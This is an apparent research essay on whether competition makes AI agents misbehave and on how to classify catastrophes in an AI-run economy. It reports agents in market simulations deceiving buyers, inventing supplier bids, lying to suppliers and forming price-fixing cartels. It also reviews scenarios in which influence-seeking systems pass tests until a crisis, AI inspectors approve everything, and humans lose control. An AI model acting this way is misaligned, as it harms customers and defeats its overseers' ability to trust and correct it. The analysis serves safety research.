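*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) subjected simulated sellers to a price war, higher platform fees or financial distress. When buyers could rely only on sellers' reputations, deception was about equally common under all three. When sellers could also back their claims with warrants, a kind of guarantee, deception almost disappeared under fees and distress but remained about as common in a price war as without warrants. This is some evidence that rivalry can weaken a safeguard that works against other pressures. However, all three conditions had several sellers, so the study compares more and less intense competition.

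Other findings are mixed. *The Energy Society* (2026) cites work in which competition between groups helped language models keep cooperating, and a simulation in which scarce resources led to more cooperative societies.

### Vending machines and price cartels

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a simulation in which an AI agent runs a vending machine business for a simulated year and deals with suppliers, prices and daily fees. The agent has no rivals in this simulation, but in the Arena version several agents run competing machines at the same location. According to Futurism, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000 on average when it ran the business alone, and joined a price-fixing cartel in the Arena.

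Later models also misbehaved in the Arena. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 invented supplier bids, broke agreements with rival agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, by Andon Labs, which built the simulation, reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three models to propose price-fixing in the Arena. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.8.

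A lone seller cannot form a cartel or break a truce, so these acts can't be used to compare versions with and without competitors. Lying to suppliers and refusing refunds are possible in both. For example, Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that another distributor had quoted a lower price, a lie that would work just as well for a seller with no competitors. Counting such acts per run in both versions, with the same model, would be a simple way to start separating the effects of competition from those of a single optimizer.

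Cartels raise a further difficulty, because the harm comes from rivals who stop competing. In an experiment described in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), two AI agents set prices for 300 rounds. The experimenters compared the final prices with the price two competing firms would set in a single round, about 1.47, and the price an owner of both firms would choose, about 1.92. Both figures assume the experiment's demand formula and a unit cost of 1. Agents that end up near 1.92 harm customers as much as a single owner would, so high prices in such an experiment are evidence of too little rivalry.

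How people set up the agents can matter more than how many there are. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied profit-seeking agents selling identical goods in markets where buyers choose the lowest price. Agents that saw their rivals' past prices and chose a new price every round could keep prices high when they played against copies of themselves. Agents that received summaries and revised their pricing only every 25 or 50 rounds moved toward the competitive price. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that auctions among language models approached the competitive price less closely than auctions among people, so adding AI traders may not bring the benefits economists expect from adding human ones.

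### A test that varies only the rivalry

El and Zou's sales market could be turned into a separating test with three conditions. All would start from copies of the same model, with the same products and the same simulated customers:

- One seller, which the experimenters reward for its sales.
- Two sellers with one owner. The experimenters reward both for their combined sales.
- Two rival sellers, each of which the experimenters reward only for its own sales.

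The customers must be free to buy nothing. If they had to buy from one of the two sellers, combined sales would be the same whatever pitches the sellers used, and the jointly owned sellers would have nothing to optimize. The comparison between jointly owned sellers and rivals matters most, because both conditions have two sellers and differ only in whether one seller can gain at the other's expense.

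Suppose a seller can be honest or exaggerate, and exaggerating leads to refunds. The table shows each seller's sales, then what is left if refunds cost an exaggerating seller the equivalent of 5 sales or 1 sale.

| | Both honest | One exaggerates | Both exaggerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 30 and 30 | 40 and 24 | 33 and 33 |
| After refunds costing 5 | 30 and 30 | 35 and 24 | 28 and 28 |
| After refunds costing 1 | 30 and 30 | 39 and 24 | 32 and 32 |

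If refunds cost 5, a joint owner does best with two honest sellers, which earn 60 together. Rivals both exaggerate, because each earns more that way whatever the other does, and together they earn only 56, so the dishonesty comes from rivalry. If refunds cost 1, the joint owner also prefers exaggeration, which earns 64 instead of 60, so removing the rivalry would change nothing. An experiment with a single refund cost could therefore support either conclusion, depending on the cost chosen, and experimenters would have to try several.

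Even if every condition has the same total number of pitches, customer decisions and training steps, the rewards might push rival models further from their starting point. The experimenters should therefore also compare models that have moved equally far, using the KL divergence that Gao and colleagues used. If rivals misrepresent their products more only because they have moved further, competition has strengthened the optimization. If they still misrepresent them more at the same distance, competition has changed the direction in which the models learn.

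Experimenters should run each condition with and without a threat of removal, since Ma and colleagues combined the threat with rivalry. To test the effect of the number of sellers, they could go from two sellers to ten, all copies of the same model, while keeping the total training fixed. They would need to check that all ten were still competing at the end, because a market that starts with many sellers can end up with little competition. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), single AI experts attracted the vast majority of customers.

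An experiment can also miss an effect of competition if the starting rate of misbehavior is very high or very low. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), bidding agents had deception rates above 84 percent before they had begun to adapt to competition, which left little room for an increase. When rates are very low, small changes are hard to detect. An experiment would need about 36,000 pitches per condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 2.28 to 2.60 percent, compared with the 1,024 that El and Zou used. Experimenters would also have to repeat the training several times, because running a probe again on the same model doesn't show how much the result depends on chance during training.

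Even this test would not capture how hard it is to stop real rivals, because the experimenters can halt every seller. They could approximate that difficulty by letting each seller choose whether to keep training for sales, then checking whether rivals continue in cases where a joint owner would stop.

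## Classifying a catastrophe in an AI-run economy

People who want to know how an AI-run economy might fail have written scenarios, because nobody can put a whole economy under one owner to test whether its AI systems would behave better. Even when they agree about the events in a scenario, they disagree about whether to call the failure misalignment or a structural problem.

### Three scenarios

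Part I of Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a future in which AI makes people much better at reaching goals that are easy to measure. A system can learn by trial and error how to win someone's vote, but not how to help that person vote wisely, because nobody can quickly check whether that person has voted wisely. People therefore rely on proxies such as profit and reported crime. At first, companies profit by serving customers, and police reduce reported crime by preventing crime. As optimization gets stronger, companies profit mostly from manipulation and theft, and police suppress complaints. Investors still own the companies, but their advisers mislead them about what their money achieves.

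Part II is about AI systems that seek influence. Training keeps whatever behavior scores well, and a system that seeks influence has a good reason to score well. Tests may not reveal this motive, because the system will try to pass them. These systems make themselves useful until a crisis, such as a war or a cyberattack, gives them more to gain from a breakdown than from cooperating.

Christiano expects the two problems to interact, and to be worse if AI progresses quickly. Once influence-seeking systems are entrenched, the slow decline of Part I can rapidly turn into a complete loss of human control.

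Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes a catastrophe driven largely by competition. In its main story, the "production web," companies adopt AI tools that automate management, and those that automate less fall behind. Automated companies in construction, utilities and other industries begin to trade mostly with each other. They sell goods to people so cheaply that nobody can make a legal case against them. But their AI systems pursue something like maximum production, and by the time people are sure of this, the companies are too well defended to stop. The companies then use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need.

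Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that keep up with the automated companies, but the ending stays the same. Critch compares this kind of process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going, and it hardly matters who is in front.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) considers culture and government as well as the economy, and argues that all three serve people partly because they depend on people. In the United States, about 60 percent of GDP pays for labor, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. If AI systems do the work, most people lose the wages that let them influence what companies produce. A government funded by taxes on AI profits also has less reason to listen to its citizens, as already happens in some states funded by oil. In the milder version,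 people remain well off but lose influence, while in the worse one they can no longer afford land, energy or food.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios and points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The scenarios are also stories, so they can show how a failure might work but not how likely it is.

### Which variants the scenarios contain

The last two columns of this table are inferences. The others follow the scenarios.

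| Scenario | What happens | Who is involved | Variant (inferred) | Fewest actors needed (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What failure looks like*, Part I | Profit stops reflecting value to customers | Many companies, or one AI laboratory | Extremal | One optimizer |
| Same | Police reduce complaints by suppressing them | Law enforcement | Causal | One optimizer |
| Same, Part II | Influence-seeking systems score well until a crisis | One computer or a whole economy | Adversarial | A developer and one system |
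| Production web | Companies that automate less fall behind | Many rivals | None (competitive selection) | Many rivals |
| Same | Production uses up what people need to live | Many companies | Extremal | One optimizer |
| *Gradual Disempowerment* | GDP grows but serves people less and less | Many companies | Extremal | One optimizer |
| Same | Tax revenue stops depending on citizens' prosperity | Competing states | Causal | One state |

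Only the fourth row requires rivals, and it describes a source of pressure rather than a variant of Goodhart's law. Regressional Goodhart is not in the table because noise usually makes the selected option disappointing rather than catastrophic, unless the noise has heavy tails.

Some of the labels are debatable. Suppressing complaints counts as adversarial if the police chief cares about promotion instead of safety. The variants can be hard to tell apart even in a controlled experiment. Gao and colleagues point out that causal Goodhart would have looked like regressional Goodhart in their data. If a reward model favored long answers because informative answers tend to be long, selection would produce longer answers that were no better, just as it would if the length scores were noisy.

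The last column also doesn't show which arrangement is most likely. Critch is sure that a single agency could cover the Earth with factories that build more factories, but he thinks this is more likely among competitors, because competition favors whoever produces faster.

### Where published schemes draw the line

In 2019, people usually divided AI risks into misuse, where someone uses AI to do harm, and accidents, where a system behaves in a way nobody intended. Someone using these categories looks for one agent who could have prevented the harm by acting differently, such as a malicious user or a careless engineer. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) added a structural perspective, arguing that in many situations the risk would be about the same whatever any one agent did.

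Their historical example is the European railways before the First World War. On one interpretation, which historians still debate, interlocking timetables forced countries to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all, which helped a crisis grow into a huge war. The railways worked as intended, and nobody had to misuse them.

They also describe a fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake and that engineers had turned off the emergency brake. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. Better engineers or less pressure on the existing ones might have helped.

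Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, sort harms by who is accountable. They begin by asking whether a unified group, such as a company or a state, is primarily accountable for creating the technology. If there is no such group, the harm is Type 1, "diffusion of responsibility," which is where they place the production web. If there is one, the type depends on what its members expected and wanted:

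- Type 2: they did not expect a major effect on society.
- Type 3: they expected a major effect but not a harmful one.
- Type 4: they foresaw harm and accepted it as a side effect.
- Types 5 and 6: they intended harm, as criminals or as a state.

In one Type 3 story, the makers of software that mediates between governments use engagement as a proxy for good mediation. The software learns to settle small disputes while making the governments' agreements so complicated that they can't manage without it. In the Type 4 story, a company's automated testing shows that the company gains users when existing users cause each other problems that only its products can solve. Employees object, but the company is making too much money to change course. The same kind of proxy fails in both stories, but the types differ in how much the makers knew.

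Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out Google DeepMind's four areas of risk:

- *Misuse*: a user tells the system to do harm, against the developer's intent.
- *Misalignment*: the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend.
- *Mistakes*: the system causes harm without knowing that it will.
- *Structural risks*: the harm arises from interactions among several people, organizations or systems, and changing one person's behavior, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented it.

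They use "knowingly" very broadly. It covers a system that has learned a harmful bias as a kind of instinct, and one whose training has convinced it that a harmful action is good.

The word "one" in the last definition causes a problem. Suppose a thousand companies each use an AI manager that falsifies safety reports, and a hundred such managers would be enough to cause a disaster. The disaster looks structural because correcting one manager would not prevent it, but it also looks like misalignment because correcting all of them would. If the managers are copies of a single model, it isn't clear whether they count as one system or a thousand.

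The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It lists loss of control under malfunctions, and effects on the labor market and human autonomy under systemic risks. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), describes loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment* begins with people losing their jobs and can end with nobody in control, so it would start as a systemic risk and end as a malfunction.

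A scheme can avoid this by describing a risk on several scales. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) rates gradual loss of control as unintentional, multi-agent and non-linear. It attributes the risk to the deep integration of many AI systems into society rather than to a single agent or event.

### Two counterfactual tests

The thousand AI managers are easier to classify if we imagine changing all of them at once. Two such changes correspond roughly to the two diagnoses:

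- *The ownership test*: would the harm remain if one owner ran every system? The systems keep their abilities and objectives, and the owner knows no more than the separate owners did. But the owner receives all the profits, bears all the companies' losses and can stop any system.
- *The intent test*: would the harm remain if every system did what its operator intended? The owners stay separate and keep competing.

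Each test has two possible answers, so there are four combinations.

| | Harm ends if systems do what operators intended | Harm remains if systems do what operators intended |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm remains under one owner** | False safety inspections | An unknown danger, or a harmful order |
| **Harm ends under one owner** | A flaw that spreads through trading | An overused water supply |

**False safety inspections.** A hundred power companies use AI inspectors. The developers rewarded the inspectors for reports that drew few complaints, so the inspectors learned to approve everything. This is misalignment, because inspectors that did what the companies wanted would find the faults. It doesn't depend on competition, because a single owner of all the power plants would get the same false reports.

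A hundred companies pump water from an underground reservoir faster than it refills. Like the fish farms that share a lake, each company keeps the whole gain from pumping more and bears only a small part of the damage. The reservoir runs dry even though every AI system follows its instructions perfectly. This is a structural failure, because a single owner would bear all the damage, which is larger than the gain, and would stop in time.

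Suppose a hundred investment funds own all the shares in a market, and their AI traders have a flaw that makes them sell whenever prices drop sharply. One fund's sales then set off the next fund's, and the market crashes. If one owner had all the funds, they could sell only to each other and would have no reason to. If the traders did what the funds intended, they wouldn't sell in a panic. Either change would prevent the crash, so it depends on both the flaw and the market, and neither can be singled out as the real cause.

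In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes. Critch and Russell give it as an example of diffuse responsibility.

**An unknown danger.** Companies order a new refrigerant, and their AI systems make exactly what was ordered. Nobody knows that it destroys the ozone layer. A single owner who was equally ignorant would order the same thing. The catastrophe comes from ignorance rather than misalignment or rivalry, and the remedy is to find out what the refrigerant does.

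**A harmful order.** An owner might also cause the harm on purpose. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that artificial general intelligence aligned with its users would create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse, and that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase that risk. For example, an owner who wants to cut off a city's food supply can do more damage if the systems obey.

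Harm that persists in both tests may also have two causes, each sufficient on its own. Suppose competition makes the companies overuse the reservoir, and a fault in their AI systems would also make them pump too much. The overuse would continue if the companies merged, because of the fault, or if the fault were corrected, because of the competition. Making both changes distinguishes this case from the refrigerant case, since the reservoir would recover and the ozone layer would not.

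### What the tests say about the scenarios

The catastrophe in *What failure looks like* is a case of misalignment. Christiano writes that if AI advanced very quickly, the same basic problems would occur inside one laboratory, and so under one owner. He also presents them as the most important problems if researchers fail to solve *intent alignment*, which means getting AI systems to try to do what their operators want.

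How to classify the production web depends on why its companies pursue production. If their boards wanted it because rivals left them no choice, the harm would pass the intent test and would end if one owner held all the companies. If the systems acquired that objective in training and no board wanted it, correcting the systems would be enough to end the harm. The story supports both readings. Competitive pressure drives the automation, but the companies' real objectives are "large and opaque networks of parameters," and worried board members can't tell whether the companies still serve people.

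In the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, society can drift away from what people want even if each AI system meets its own local specification. They therefore consider it insufficient to align individual systems with their designers' intentions.

The ownership test gives a less obvious result for their scenario. They expect competition to force companies and states to replace people, and a single owner would be under less pressure to do it. But once people had been replaced, a merger would not restore anyone's wages, and the government still wouldn't need citizens' taxes. Most people would depend on the owner's goodwill. The harm would probably remain, even though it arises from how incentives interact. The test therefore detects rivalry but not other structural causes, such as the division between one owner and a billion people who own nothing.

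### From variants to remedies

The strongest reason to identify the variant is practical. It indicates which remedies have a chance of working.

| What goes wrong | Remedy that could work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Better proxies, and lower expectations of the winner | Test AI managers again before promoting the one with the best record |
| Extremal | Limits on optimization, such as quantilization | Cap water use at levels that hydrologists have studied |
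| Causal | Causal models and small trials | Check what else reduces complaints before rewarding police for reducing them |
| Adversarial | Oversight of agents, and proxies they can't easily influence | Survey crime victims without involving the police |
| Competitive selection | Coordination among rivals | Make every company that uses the reservoir obey the same limit |

The wrong remedy can be useless even if people carry it out well. An accurate count of complaints still leaves out crimes that victims were afraid to report. Honest AI managers would not save the reservoir, and dishonest safety inspectors would stay dishonest under a binding limit on water use.

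Critch and Russell describe a case where a better proxy would help. An email assistant suggests replies, explains its reasons, and learns from how often people send its suggestions. People rely on it more when it makes them nervous about offending someone, so it gradually makes millions of people more distrustful. Its makers later wish they had also asked users how they felt about their email. One company could have added that question on its own.

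Critch recommends two kinds of intervention for the production web. The first is to give every AI agent a strong preference against pushing people aside or wiping them out, and the second is to reduce competitive pressure and introduce more cooperative ways of interacting. Critch considers both valuable and "arguably necessary." Critch and Russell add that regulators will need to oversee algorithms much as they oversee food and drugs. They also want an institution that watches how the world's computing systems interact, because a harmful pattern may be invisible to every company that contributes to it.

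Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP and the proportion of major corporate decisions made by AI. They also discuss requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing revenue from AI, and developing AI delegates to represent people's interests. They expect direct limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps. The more profit a limit costs companies, the more they gain by evading it, and a country that imposes limits may become less competitive with countries that don't.

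Their measurements would be proxies too. If a government fined companies for letting AI make too many decisions, a company could hire people to approve whatever its AI system proposed. The measured share of human decisions would rise without giving people any more control, which would be an example of causal Goodhart.

Technical work can support political work even when each variant of Goodhart's law is matched to its own remedy. Shah and colleagues leave structural risks out of their technical plan because addressing those risks often requires new norms or institutions. But they point out that if developers can train a model to follow any target, regulators can impose requirements that would otherwise be too vague to enforce.

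### What the variant leaves open

Knowing the variant of Goodhart's law is much less useful for deciding whether a catastrophe came from misalignment or structural causes. Regressional, extremal and causal Goodhart can occur in all three arrangements, and adversarial Goodhart does not require rivals. Extremal Goodhart, for example, can describe both a single company that pumps too much by mistake and a hundred companies that pump too much because they compete.

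Critch and Russell classify the mediation software as Type 3 because its makers meant well. It would be Type 4 if the makers had known about the damage and carried on for profit, and Type 1 if many companies had developed and spread such software with nobody primarily accountable. In all three cases, engagement would stop tracking good mediation for the same reason. Knowing the Goodhart variant would help someone choose a better measure, but not decide whether to train the makers, fine them or regulate an industry.

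Real cases can also have more than one kind of cause. In Uber's case, a single owner of all self-driving cars would not have feared looking bad next to competitors, but its engineers might still have turned off the brake to save their unit. Critch imagines two countries whose automatic defense systems each retaliate against any apparent attack. One system malfunctions and starts a war that kills everyone. Better detectors or less distrust between the countries would have made this less likely. Critch concludes that "accident" and "structural" can both correctly describe the same event.

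The mixture can change over time. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano sees no clear line between a proxy that has broken down completely and a system that isn't pursuing the proxy at all. A company's AI manager might start by raising profits in ways that no longer help customers and end by keeping the profits for itself. The first stage is extremal and the last is adversarial, but there may be no clear point where one becomes the other.

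### What did the operator intend?

The intent test has a deeper problem, because an operator's intentions can be unclear. Suppose a water company's board tells its AI manager to maximize profit, and the manager pumps as much as it can. There are at least three ways to describe what the board intended:

- It intended what it said, so the manager did as intended.
- It intended what its members would approve of after seeing the results. They might be horrified by the empty reservoir, in which case the manager was misaligned.
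- It intended the best result available while its rivals kept pumping. The board would have preferred a limit on everyone, but without one it wanted its share of the water. The manager did as intended, and the failure was structural.

All three can be true of the same board on the same day.

The production web has a similar ambiguity. In Critch's 2021 version, the companies pursue something like maximum production. In Critch and Russell's 2023 version, they pursue a mixture of profitability, size, market share and social status, which their AI systems learned by imitating human business leaders. Those systems might be doing what the leaders did without doing what the leaders would have wanted for their children. Critch and Russell also warn that there may be no well-defined "creator's intent" when several AI systems with different objectives are involved.

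Different definitions of alignment add to the confusion. Shah and colleagues define misalignment by the developer's intent, and say they would classify most failures involving many people and many AI systems as structural. Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" for how well something satisfies what people want, and they apply it to economies, cultures and states as well as AI systems. On their definition, a misaligned economy can consist entirely of aligned AI systems. The two groups could agree on every fact about a catastrophe and still disagree about whether to call it misalignment.

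### Three ways to answer

In an exchange with Critch, Christiano called the production web misalignment too. He argued that a system that keeps its board satisfied from day to day while drifting away from what the board really wants is a standard example of the problem alignment research tries to solve. An aligned manager would tell the board where things were heading and look for an agreement with other companies, since the outcome is bad for all of them. Another participant added that governments would also have aligned advisers, and that a few powerful governments could act on the warning.

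Critch replied to Christiano that the boards would have told their AI managers to stop checking in. Regular meetings slow a company down, so each board gives them up to stay competitive, while wishing that the others wouldn't. Each manager is then following instructions, but the boards lack an agreement with one another. Critch therefore thinks an additional researcher could do more good by working on bargaining and cooperation than on making individual systems obey.

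Part of this disagreement is about how much a company loses by continuing to serve people. Suppose a company's growth rate is proportional to the share of its income it reinvests. Most companies reinvest 99 percent, but one reinvests only 95 percent and spends the rest on people. By the time its rivals have grown 10,000-fold, that company has grown about 6,900-fold. It has lost less than a third of its relative size and still has plenty to spend. This supports Christiano, who thinks that preserving human values requires very little sacrifice if researchers can align individual systems.

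Now suppose that checking in with the board halves a company's growth rate. When its rivals have grown 10,000-fold, it has grown only 100-fold, so its relative size has fallen by 99 percent. If the rivals grow by 30 percent a year, this takes 35 years. At 3 percent a year, it takes about three centuries, which leaves much more time to negotiate. Critch's worry is therefore most serious if human oversight is slow and the economy is fast. (Taxes and regulation could change the result in either case.)

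The two sides are closer than their labels suggest. Christiano has also said that competitive pressure to develop AI is, in a sense, the only reason there is a problem, because people could otherwise wait until AI was safe. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, assumes that intent alignment remains unsolved, but lists collective action problems among the reasons why society might fail to correct its course. For example, a police chief who gives up a biased prediction algorithm may see reported crime rise and lose the job, so the chief has a non-technical reason to keep a technically flawed algorithm.

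AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics* questions how much harm structural causes can explain. It says its contributors know of no case in which such dynamics threatened humanity's existence, and that AI could also improve them. For instance, better information about who is ahead might discourage an arms race, since uncertainty about the winner is part of the reason to race. These are reasons to doubt that the risk is large, but an AI-run economy would also depend less on people than any past case did.

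Other writers object to choosing between the labels. Shah and colleagues say that their four areas are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive, and that a mixed case calls for remedies from each area involved. Zwetsloot and Dafoe offered the structural perspective as an addition to the other two. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022) agrees that the categories overlap. It adds that reserving "structural" for risks where structural causes are especially important makes the category's boundaries vague.

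The labels also affect whom people blame. In a discussion of the post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, Rohin Shah says that "accident" can imply blame when a company has released a product, as with Boeing and the crashes of its 737 MAX. "Structural" suggests that no particular person or organization was at fault. A company that knowingly releases a dangerous system because its rivals are about to do the same might therefore prefer to call the result structural. It may have been under real pressure, but it still chose to release the system. Another participant suggests that much of the risk may lie in negligence of this kind, where nobody intends the harm but somebody could have prevented it.
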